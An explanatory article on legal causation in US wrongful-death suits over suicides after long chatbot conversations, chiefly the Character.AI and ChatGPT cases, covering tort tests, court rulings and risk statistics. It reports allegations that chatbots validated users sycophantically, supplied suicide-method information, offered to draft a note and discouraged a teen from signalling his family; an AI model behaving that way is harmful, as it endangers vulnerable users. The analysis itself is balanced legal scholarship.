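# Who is causally responsible when a person dies by suicide after long conversations with an AI chatbot

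## The question and the lawsuits that raised it

An AI chatbot is a program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Modern chatbots can carry on a conversation for months. Some users come to treat a chatbot as a friend or therapist, and a small number of those users have died by suicide. Since 2024, families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over these deaths, and several state governments have since brought their own suits. The dispute is over whether a chatbot's words, or the design that produced them, can count as a cause of a person's suicide and, if so, who is responsible.

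These cases involve developers, the companies that train a model and set how it behaves, and deployers, which offer a model to users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, whereas a school or a small app company that builds on someone else's model is only a deployer.

Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour. Readers elsewhere can contact a local crisis line or emergency number.

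Two cases involving teenage boys shaped the debate. Most of what the public knows about them comes from court filings by the parents' lawyers, so the accounts below are allegations except where both sides agree.

### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, then rated for ages 12 and up, lets people chat with characters modelled on celebrities, fictional figures or professionals. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised his mother's account in *Order* (2025). Sewell talked mainly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, often romantically and sometimes sexually, and also with one presented as a licensed therapist. His mother alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room, quit a school basketball team, and wrote in a journal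 that he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with.

Sewell's parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and attributed his problems to social media. In late February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the character, and died by suicide moments later, about ten and a half months after he first opened the app.

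The detail about the therapist could help either side. Perhaps the adults around Sewell missed the cause of his distress because nobody had told them about the chatbot. But the therapist, who saw him at the time, also found a diagnosable condition and explained it another way, and any defence lawyer would tell a jury so. The final messages are also hard to interpret. As the order reproduces them, neither Sewell nor the character mentions suicide outright, and the family's case depends on reading the character's reply as encouragement of something Sewell had only hinted at.

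Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Her lawyers describe *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company. She named the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google as defendants. Both men had worked on an earlier chatbot at Google, which rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. PolitiFact reported that Character Technologies denied the allegations. In their first motions, the defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the claims and that the app is not a "product" under product liability law. They said less about what led to Sewell's death. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

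### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for homework in geometry, chemistry and Spanish. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for his parents, by late autumn he was writing about anxiety and numbness, the deaths of his grandmother and his dog, and then suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods from January 2025, discouraged him from leaving a sign his family might have noticed, and offered to draft a suicide note. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025.

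According to the parents' lawyers, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported that the lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's own systems had allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm. A reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline presumably counts as a mention, so the 1,275 figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The flags bear more directly on responsibility because, if the figure is accurate, OpenAI had a record of the danger while the conversations were still going on.

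Much of the parents' case concerns decisions that OpenAI's staff made before Adam typed anything about suicide. They blame a memory feature that stored personal details, human-like mannerisms, constant availability, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and validate the user even when this is unwarranted. They also blame two changes to OpenAI's instructions for its models. In May 2024, they allege, the company dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm and instructed it to stay in the conversation instead. In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The parents note that Adam's use rose sharply after the second change. That is some evidence, though not strong evidence, because his use might have risen in the same way if his distress was deepening for other reasons.

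The parents are offering two possible causes, particular replies and the design behind them. The distinction matters in court because nobody can sue a chatbot, so the plaintiffs have to tie the death to something that a company or a person did. People at OpenAI chose the design but did not write the replies.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company called the death a tragedy and said that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. Its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had pointed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also wrote that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that he told the chatbot people around him had ignored his cries for help. In a passage that Radio Royal reprinted, they argued that if anything counts as a cause, it was at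 least partly Adam's own "misuse" of the product. They said he had used it without a parent's consent, used it to discuss self-harm, and got around its safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing and said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

Outsiders have had trouble judging whose account of the chats is right. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the parents' original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

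### Cause, blame and payment

Edelson and OpenAI are partly addressing different questions. So are many people in the public argument, who tend to confuse three questions: whether the chatbot caused the death, whether anyone is to blame, and whether anyone should pay.

Whether ChatGPT was a cause of Adam Raine's death is a factual question about what would have happened without it or with a better version of it. His earlier suicidal thoughts matter most here, since they suggest that he might have died anyway. But they don't settle the question, because a death can have several causes, and showing that an illness was one of them doesn't rule out the chatbot as another.

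Blame depends on how people behaved given what they knew or should have known. The hundred-odd referrals to help and the 377 flags bear mainly on blame. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care, and the flags are evidence that it didn't take enough. Blame and causation can easily exist without each other. A driver who is texting behaves badly even if the cyclist he hits swerved so suddenly that no driver could have stopped, and a careful driver may cause a death without deserving any blame.

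Who must pay is a separate question, which courts and legislatures decide partly on policy grounds. They sometimes make a blameless company pay because it earns money from a risky product and can spread the cost over its customers. In other cases a blameworthy company doesn't have to pay, for instance because they want to protect speech. A company may also pay to end a lawsuit without admitting anything.

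### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is the ordinary legal claim for harm caused by someone's carelessness. To win, the plaintiff has to show that each of five things is more likely true than not.

The defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming them. Drivers owe this duty to everyone else on the road, but a passer-by usually has no duty to rescue a stranger. The defendant must also have breached the duty by taking less than reasonable care. The Raines allege, for example, that OpenAI cut its safety testing short to release a new model ahead of competitors.

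The breach must also have been a factual cause, or but-for cause, of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. California and some other states have juries apply the substantial factor test, which requires that the conduct contributed more than trivially to the harm. The breach must also have been a proximate cause. Proximate cause, also called "scope of liability", is the legal limit on which factual causes a defendant must answer for. A limit is necessary because factual causes can be traced back indefinitely. Whoever sold Adam Raine his computer was arguably a factual cause of every chat he had on it, but nobody thinks the seller should be sued. Judges and juries usually set the limit partly by considering foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of this kind. Finally, there must be damage, which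 nobody disputes in these cases.

Courts also consider the dead person's own decision when they assess proximate cause. Suppose a builder leaves a pit uncovered and a stranger pushes someone into it. The push is an intervening act, an act by someone other than the defendant that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. If a court decides that the push relieves the builder of liability, the push is a superseding cause. The builder's carelessness is still a factual cause, because the victim would have been unhurt had there been no pit. An intervening act can also be the victim's own. Under the traditional suicide rule, courts treated a suicide as a superseding cause, so others were not liable for it. In its misuse argument, OpenAI makes a related claim, that the cause was what Adam himself did.

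Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company failed to take reasonable care. In the chatbot cases, the families mostly allege a design defect, meaning a flaw in the product's design rather than in the making of one item, or a failure to warn of a danger. The Raines plead both theories under strict liability and again under negligence, so that they still have a claim if a court decides ChatGPT is not a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law-journal article, notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service and predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will probably be decided on causation. Strict liability claims also require the plaintiff to connect the defect to the death.

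The remaining claims in the Raines' *Complaint* (2025) are a wrongful death claim, which compensates the survivors for what they have lost; a survival action, which continues the claim that the dead person could have brought; and a claim under California's unfair competition law.

In a criminal case, a prosecutor acts on behalf of the public, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and usually has to show a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. A human defendant who is convicted can go to prison. The families' suits are civil, but some borrow from criminal law. According to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, four of the suits against OpenAI base negligence claims on California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one of those four also invokes the manslaughter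 statute. This doctrine, called negligence per se, lets a plaintiff use the violation of a statute to prove or presume that the defendant was careless. It doesn't make the company a criminal defendant, and the plaintiff must still prove causation.

### What a motion to dismiss decides

In May 2025, Judge Conway granted in part and denied in part the *Garcia* defendants' motions to dismiss, and most of the case went forward. Her ruling was not a finding that Character.AI had any part in Sewell's death.

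A motion to dismiss comes before the parties have exchanged evidence. The judge has only the complaint and the legal arguments, and must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true and draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. The judge then decides whether those facts would support a plausible legal claim. Bare legal conclusions need not be accepted, but the alleged facts on which causation depends, such as how Sewell's state of mind changed after he started using the app, must be. The parties would have tested those allegations later, through documents, expert witnesses and cross-examination.

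The court in *Garcia* made no finding on whether a chatbot caused a boy's death. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, on terms they did not make public. The order remains useful for its legal analysis of duty, speech, products and Google's role.

### Where the cases stand in December 2026

On February 3, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together 12 California suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her before dying by suicide. The judge paused all 12 cases until a single coordination judge could take over.

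Coordinating the cases keeps courts from having to decide the same legal points a dozen times, but it can't produce a common answer on causation because the people involved differ so much. In the cases that the plaintiffs' lawyers first put forward, the five people who died by suicide were between 16 and 48 years old. Other plaintiffs are alive and claim psychological harm. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment and said that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases.

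A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a California court in June over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In October the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued in San Francisco. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he was healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into bleak philosophical conversations. They also say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is accurate, OpenAI can't simply reuse its answer in *Raine*, where it pointed to years of earlier suicidal thoughts. But this account comes from his lawyers' press release, and he may have had troubles that nobody recorded.

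Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a brief local report, counts 33 coordinated suits as of December 1 and identifies the judge as Ethan Schulman. It also says OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take the cases outside product liability law. A separate federal suit concerns the killing of Suzanne Adams and the death of her son, whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly validated. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that OpenAI had failed to stop that suit. That outcome, like the ruling in *Garcia*, does not establish anything about cause.

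Google's legal exposure so far has come largely through Character.AI. By November 2025 the two organisations behind Garcia's suit, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, were representing five more families against Character.AI, its founders and Google.

States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but closely coordinated suits, with the same outside counsel and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. The suits list suicide as an example of harm, along with violence, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions.

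A state that sues over deceptive claims can generally win by showing that the claims were misleading, without proving that a chatbot caused anyone's death. These suits may therefore end in large payments and public blame without settling the causal question. The families suing OpenAI, however, must prove causation. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) appeared on December 1, they were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible, and there is no public sign yet of a trial date or verdict in any of their cases.

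## Whether the death would have happened without the chatbot

OpenAI and Adam Raine's parents quote from the same chats but reach opposite conclusions about whether ChatGPT was a factual cause of his death. They disagree partly about the evidence, but lawyers also have several tests for factual cause, which can give different results when a death has many causes. And people who ask whether he would have died anyway rarely say which alternative they are comparing with the actual events.

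### Tests for a factual cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test as by far the dominant explicit test in tort and criminal law, and attributes its appeal to our interest in whether someone's actions made a difference.

Under the but-for test, a death can have more than one cause. In an invented case, a man has severe depression, the sister who usually looks after him is away, and a chatbot encourages his wish to die. If removing any one of these conditions would have prevented his death, all three are but-for causes of it.

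The but-for test can fail when there are more causes than the death required. In the textbook example, two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it at the same time. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Similarly, suppose that any two of the invented man's three troubles would have been enough to cause his death. Without the chatbot he still dies, because he is ill and alone. The same is true if we remove his illness or his sister's absence instead, so none of the three counts as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It may not be rare in suicide, where the family can often list several troubles and nobody knows how many were needed to cause the death.

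California courts use the substantial factor test, partly to deal with such cases. The leading decision concerns Damechie Mitchell, a 12-year-old who could not swim and who drowned in 1985 on a trip to a lake with a friend's family. While the friend's mother was in the restroom and his father slept, the children took a paddleboard out, and the friend's horseplay in deep water tipped it over. A jury found the family negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death. Chief Justice Lucas (1991) held in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* that the jury instruction, which contained a but-for test, had probably misled the jurors.

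His main complaint was that the wording could lead jurors to focus on whatever was closest to the harm in time or space. In one experiment, 23% of people took "proximate cause" to mean "approximate cause", "estimated cause" or something they had made up. Focusing on the closest event matters in suicide cases because that event is always the person's own act, so jurors who look no further won't consider whether a chatbot was also a cause.

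Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), jurors now decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed. The contribution must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The standard is low, since the California notes quote a ruling that even a very minor force is a substantial factor if it actually causes harm. New Jersey Courts' *Charge 6.12* defines the term similarly.

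However, the instruction's optional last sentence brings back the but-for test by saying that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges should omit that sentence when independent causes, each enough by itself to cause the harm, were operating at the same time. In a 2017 suit over cigarettes, a California appeals court applied this exception to cases like the invented man's, where more than one combination of some of the causes would have been enough. Otherwise the two tests nearly always give the same result, and a family suing OpenAI in California will probably have to satisfy both.

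Lucas also worried that defence lawyers would exploit the word "substantial" by arguing that a company's conduct, though plainly a but-for cause, contributed too little to count. A chatbot company could easily make this argument by comparing a few months of chat with years of illness. Lucas answered that a defendant with a small share of the fault should pay less but still be liable.

Richard Wright, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, has argued for a more exact definition. Under his NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), a condition is a cause if it belongs to a group of conditions, all actually present, that were together enough to produce the harm and would not have been enough without it. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that an effect follows from a whole set of conditions even though we usually call only one of them the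 cause. In the invented case, the chatbot and the illness form a sufficient set, and the illness alone would not have been enough. So the chatbot is a cause, and by the same reasoning so are the illness and the sister's absence.

NESS is hard to apply to a suicide because we don't know which conditions are sufficient for one. We know roughly how much fire it takes to burn down a house, but we have no law of nature from which to work out that depression plus encouragement is enough for a suicide, and many people live through severe depression in bad company. An expert who applies NESS will probably end up guessing whether the illness alone would have been enough, which is much the same guess that the but-for test requires. NESS also counts a great many things as causes, including the man's electricity supply, since that belongs to a sufficient set too. Wright and Puppe can accept this because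 they want the word "cause" to describe only what happened, with separate rules for deciding who is responsible.

A bereaved family may not want to rely on overdetermination, because they would have to argue that other things were enough to kill the person they lost, which is close to what OpenAI wants to prove. It is also unclear whether the argument would succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts almost always hold a defendant liable even when the other sufficient cause was a natural event or condition. But Wright and Puppe list a "no worse off" limit on liability, which protects a defendant if the injury almost certainly would have happened anyway because of something for which nobody is responsible. A long illness would be the most obvious example.

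### Compared with what?

Each of these tests involves removing something from the sequence of events, and the answer depends on what is removed and what replaces it.

The broadest comparison is with a world in which Adam never used a chatbot. If the allegations are true, the parents' case looks fairly strong here, because that world lacks the chatbot's information about methods, its offer to draft a note and the hundreds of chats a day. But he would have spent those hours on something else, perhaps another company's chatbot. If that chatbot would have given him the same replies, the but-for test would excuse OpenAI, which seems wrong. Courts generally reject that result too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when one sufficient cause takes effect before another can, courts hold whoever is responsible for the first liable and ignore the second.

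Courts normally make a narrower comparison. Wright and Puppe describe the requirement as causation by "the wrongful aspect of the defendant's conduct", and in California's instruction "conduct" likewise means the culpable act or omission. Because offering a chatbot to the public is not in itself culpable, the plaintiffs have to compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had offered the same chatbot without the alleged defect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a plaintiff blamed a defect in a car for ankles broken in a crash. The California Supreme Court held that GM was entitled to a jury instruction that the defect was not a substantial factor if the crash would have broken them anyway. OpenAI can similarly argue that, even if the chatbot was flawed, the death would have happened without the flaw.

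Whether the person would have lived without the defect depends on which defect is removed. A memorandum by plaintiffs' lawyers in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists several, including the memory feature and sycophancy, which the Raines also blame, and a push to keep every conversation going. A less sycophantic ChatGPT might have challenged a despairing user, who might then have listened or might have stopped confiding in it. A ChatGPT without memory would not have remembered his earlier conversations, but could still have answered a dangerous question. The more features the plaintiffs remove, the easier it is to believe that the person would have lived, but the harder it is to argue that they are describing the same product with a flaw repaired, since a ChatGPT without any of these features would be something like a search engine.

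Defenders of chatbots can point out that much of what a chatbot tells a user is also available through a search engine. The Raines anticipate this argument in their complaint, alleging that ChatGPT "wasn't just providing information" but was cultivating a relationship with Adam and drawing him away from the people who supported him, in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025). The comparison with search engines hurts the parents' case if the information caused the harm, although OpenAI would still need to explain why Adam would have looked it up, when it can easily show only that he could have. But if the relationship caused the harm, the comparison helps the parents, because a search engine doesn't offer a relationship and so seems a poor substitute for seven months of conversation, even if it seems a fair one for a single factual reply.

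One can therefore consistently believe that the hypothetical man would have lived if he had never used a chatbot, would have died even if the company had turned off the chatbot's memory feature, and might have lived or died if he had had only a search engine. Someone who says flatly that the chatbot did or didn't cause his death has usually chosen one of these comparisons without saying so.

### OpenAI's denial in *Raine*

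OpenAI denied in a November 2025 filing that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Metz's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death by suicide* reports that the company cited his earlier suicidal thoughts, the cries for help that he said people had ignored, and the many times ChatGPT referred him to help. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that OpenAI also questioned how far any "cause" can be attributed to the death. No court has ruled on these arguments. In August 2026, Judge Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

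Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are the strongest part of this defence because they could explain his death without ChatGPT. But OpenAI says he had had these thoughts for years, so they can't by themselves explain why he died in April 2025. Something may have changed before then. It could have been his use of ChatGPT, but his parents' complaint also mentions other changes, including the death of his grandmother.

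More than 100 referrals did not save him, so mentioning a hotline more often probably would not have either. But this is only a weak answer to his parents, who argue that a safer ChatGPT would have refused to discuss methods at all and would have ended the conversation.

Even if OpenAI is right about everything in Adam's history, his parents can reply that a death may have concurrent causes. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. OpenAI therefore gains little by showing that illness or loneliness contributed, though evidence that they would have led to the same death without ChatGPT would help it. The parents have the burden of proof on this point, so they need to persuade a jury that the same death probably would not have happened without ChatGPT.

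They can also argue that ChatGPT hastened his death. Everyone dies, so causing a death always means bringing it forward. Even if Adam would otherwise have died a year later, ChatGPT was still a cause of his death in April 2025. A death at 16 and a death at 17 are hard to see as "the same harm" under the jury instruction, though a jury might award less money for the loss of a year than for the loss of a lifetime. Lucas quotes a leading textbook, which says the substantial factor test helps where a similar but not identical result would have followed anyway. But the law on hastening is unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists harms that a defendant merely accelerates among the cases where judges seem to treat causation as a matter of degree, and calls their treatment puzzling.

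The parents' best reply may be the rule that a defendant takes the victim as found. Lawyers often explain it with the example of a man who has an unusually thin skull. If a careless blow that would only bruise most people kills him, whoever struck him is liable for his death. The rule also covers a victim's beliefs. In the English case *Regina v. Blaue*, a stabbed woman refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she would die without it, and the court still held her attacker responsible for her death.

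OpenAI's best evidence in *Raine* is Adam's years of suicidal thoughts. They may show that he would have died anyway, but they may also show that he was unusually easy to hurt, which under the thin-skull rule doesn't excuse whoever hurt him. The rule makes a defendant responsible for the full effect of what it did to a fragile person, but the plaintiff must first show that there was an effect. If the thin-skulled man was about to collapse from a stroke when he was hit, and the blow did nothing to him, his family can't use the rule to hold the attacker responsible for the collapse.

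### Failing to stop a conversation

Adam's parents claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had apparently decided in advance not to end such conversations. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the *New York Times* that the company trained ChatGPT to continue conversations with users who talk about suicide and direct them to helplines, because users find being cut off jarring.

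To apply the but-for test to an omission, we have to judge whether the missing act would have prevented the harm. This usually takes more guesswork than judging what would have happened without an act that did occur. If ChatGPT had ended the conversation, Adam might have gone to his parents. He might also have opened another app, or been left with nobody to talk to, which is presumably what OpenAI's staff feared.

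The law is also more reluctant to impose liability for omissions than for acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are usually not liable for failing to prevent a harm, even when they could easily have prevented it. The exceptions are people who have undertaken to help, people who created the danger, and people with a special status, such as parents. The Raines could try to use the first two by arguing that ChatGPT had taken on the role of a confidant and that its design had made Adam worse.

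Overdetermination also works differently for omissions. Suppose a company sends no warning to the invented man's sister, who would not have read one anyway. Either failure alone would have left him without help. Courts have mostly held that neither party is liable for two omissions like these, although both fire-setters are liable in the case of the two fires. OpenAI's point about ignored cries for help therefore weakens a claim that it should have alerted the family more than it weakens a claim about what ChatGPT wrote. But a parent who misses a teenager's hints might still react at once to a company's message that their child is in danger.

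Acts and omissions can be hard to tell apart. A driver who fails to brake has omitted something, but most people would say that he drove into the pedestrian. The plaintiffs can similarly describe the failure to interrupt as part of running a defective product. Another of the Raines' allegations only resembles an omission. They say that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from leaving a sign his family might have noticed, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported their broader claim that it systematically isolated him from people he loved. Philosophers compare this to stopping a lifeguard from reaching a swimmer. Courts often treat the person who stops the lifeguard as a cause of the drowning, whereas a stranger who stays on the beach is not liable. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT's reply was more like stopping the lifeguard, though his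 family might still not have seen the sign in time.

### From many users to one person

Lawyers in cases about drugs and chemicals distinguish general causation, whether a thing can cause a kind of harm at all, from specific causation, whether it did so in a particular case. The claim in the San Francisco Superior Court memorandum that chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users is about general causation. Even if it is true, it doesn't explain why any particular user became ill.

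It is debatable how much evidence of general causation the families need. The cases cited in California's notes require expert testimony when the causal question is beyond common experience, and otherwise let jurors rely on ordinary experience. Jurors know from ordinary experience that one person can talk another into something, but they may well need an epidemiologist to tell them whether a memory feature or a sycophantic style raises the risk of suicide.

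An epidemiologist would probably express the answer as a relative risk (RR), the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among similar people who were not. If exposure raises the risk, one can estimate what share of the deaths among exposed people would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this share the probability of causation:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

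The formula divides the extra risk by the total risk. Suppose that among a million people who don't use a chatbot, 20 die by suicide in a year. The table shows what happens among a million otherwise identical people who do use one. All inputs are invented.

| Relative risk | Deaths among users | Deaths beyond the expected 20 | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
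| 3 | 60 | 40 | 67% |

If all we know about a user who died is that he was one of the 60 in the bottom row, there is a two in three chance that he would have lived through the year without the chatbot. Courts look for a relative risk above 2 because the plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not, and a relative risk of exactly 2 makes it only as likely as not. The Judicial Council of California quotes a ruling that when the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced", the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant.

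The calculation depends on assumptions that may well fail for chatbots. It assumes that the relative risk reflects the effect chatbots have on people, rather than a greater tendency of people already in distress to confide in them. It also assumes that the person who died resembles the people in the study, including in how they used the chatbot, but a boy who had 300 chats a day with ChatGPT was not a typical user.

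The formula can also miss deaths that a chatbot caused. Suppose 40 people would have died without chatbots, and chatbots save 20 of them but cause the deaths of 20 others. The total is still 40, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even though chatbots caused half of the deaths. Likewise, a chatbot that hastened deaths by a few months, all within the year of the study, would leave the yearly total unchanged.

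The probability of causation also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. In an invented example, there are 20 deaths per million without any chatbot, 24 with the chatbot as sold, and 10 with a safer version that helps more people than it harms. Compared with no chatbot, the relative risk is 1.2 and the probability of causation is 17%. Compared with the safer version, the relative risk is 2.4 and the probability is 58%. On these statistics, a plaintiff suing over the same death would lose with the first comparison and could win with the second. A company could therefore be right that its product hardly raises the risk of suicide, and a family could still be right that the defect probably killed their son.

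Wright and Puppe argue that a statistical probability is not enough to decide an individual case, because the law should require jurors to form at least a minimal belief about what happened, and usually does. That seems right insofar as there is usually other evidence. For example, a relative risk of 3 would not help the family of someone who made a firm plan before first opening the app, while a family whose son was doing well until a chatbot began encouraging suicide could still succeed with a relative risk of 1.5.

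Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement where individual proof is impossible. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims*, a plaintiff can show that a company's asbestos contributed to the total dose, and so to the risk of cancer, without showing that its particular fibres caused the disease. This is a special rule for asbestos, which everyone already accepts can cause cancer. A family could argue by analogy that ChatGPT added to a person's total despair, but whether chatbots can cause suicide is still disputed, and nobody can measure despair as a dose.

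### Degrees of responsibility

The tests for a factual cause give a yes-or-no answer. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question. In their example, if a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, the result depends on each of the six winning votes, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

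In the invented case, any two of three things were enough to cause the man's death: the chatbot, his illness and the absence of the sister who cared for him. His death would have depended on the chatbot only if one other thing had been different, such as his sister coming home, so k is 1 and the chatbot's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The illness and the sister's absence score the same. Each of the three would score 1 if the death had required all of them, and 1/3 if any one alone had been enough.

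A jury could not use these scores as shares to divide damages, because three scores of 1/2 add up to more than one. The scores also ignore conduct. A sister on a short holiday gets the same score as a company that disregarded warnings, and so does an illness, which nobody can hold responsible for anything. The scores also depend on which troubles we list. If the man had also lost his job, and any two of the four troubles had been enough to lead to his death, the chatbot's score would fall to 1/3 even though its behavior was the same.

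The larger problem is that measuring responsibility this way requires knowing how many causes were enough, and nobody knows that in a real suicide. Chockler and Halpern deal with uncertainty through a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations a person thought possible when they acted. This is closer to the question of what a company should have known, but it requires probabilities that the two sides in *Raine* would be unlikely to agree on.

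### What a chat log can prove

These cases are unusual because nearly all of the alleged cause is recorded in writing. A complete log can show what ChatGPT wrote, when, and in reply to what. It can also show who first mentioned suicide, how many times ChatGPT referred the user to help, and whether those referrals came before or after its worst replies. If a user describes a settled plan in his first message, the chatbot didn't give him the idea, though it may still have helped him carry it out.

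Trends in a log are harder to interpret. The Raines' lawyers counted self-harm language in 1.6% of Adam's chats in January 2025 and 17% in April. The percentages would be the same whether ChatGPT deepened his distress, he turned to ChatGPT because of his distress, or both.

Engineers could test how the chatbot would have answered without the alleged defect by giving the user's logged messages to a version of the model that lacks it. They would need to repeat this many times because the model's replies vary. But after the first reply that differed, the real user would have written something different back, and no log contains what he would have written. So the experiment can't show how he would have behaved with the safer chatbot.

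A chat log also doesn't contain a person's reasons. People sometimes write to chatbots to test them or get a reaction, and some invent a story to get around a refusal. Even a sincere explanation of why someone wants to die is that person's own theory, and may leave out what mattered most. Adam's log doesn't show which replies he reread, which he ignored, or what happened at school that day. OpenAI's claim that people ignored his cries for help has the same weakness, because the chats can prove only that he wrote this. Confirming it would require asking the people around him, who may remember it differently.

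To prove causation in California, a plaintiff doesn't have to rule out every possibility that the defendant's conduct was not a cause, according to a ruling quoted by the Judicial Council of California. If the conduct might ordinarily be expected to produce a result, and that result followed, jurors may conclude that the two are connected. A jury could reasonably draw that conclusion from a log in which a chatbot urges a hesitating boy on and he dies within the hour. The conclusion would be harder to reach from months of homework help, sympathy and hotline numbers that included a few terrible replies.

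## What studies show about chatbots and suicidal thinking

Whether a chatbot could have led a particular person to suicide depends partly on how chatbots affect people in general. Researchers have run trials, searched medical records, counted how many users write about suicide, and tested how models reply to invented users in distress. Nobody seems to have measured whether chatbots raise or lower the number of people who die by suicide. Most studies measure related things, such as loneliness or the quality of a reply, and it is hard to judge how much we can infer about deaths from the results.

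### How many users write about suicide

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this comes to about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some people in more than one group. It warned that the estimates might change materially, but it does not appear to have published newer ones.

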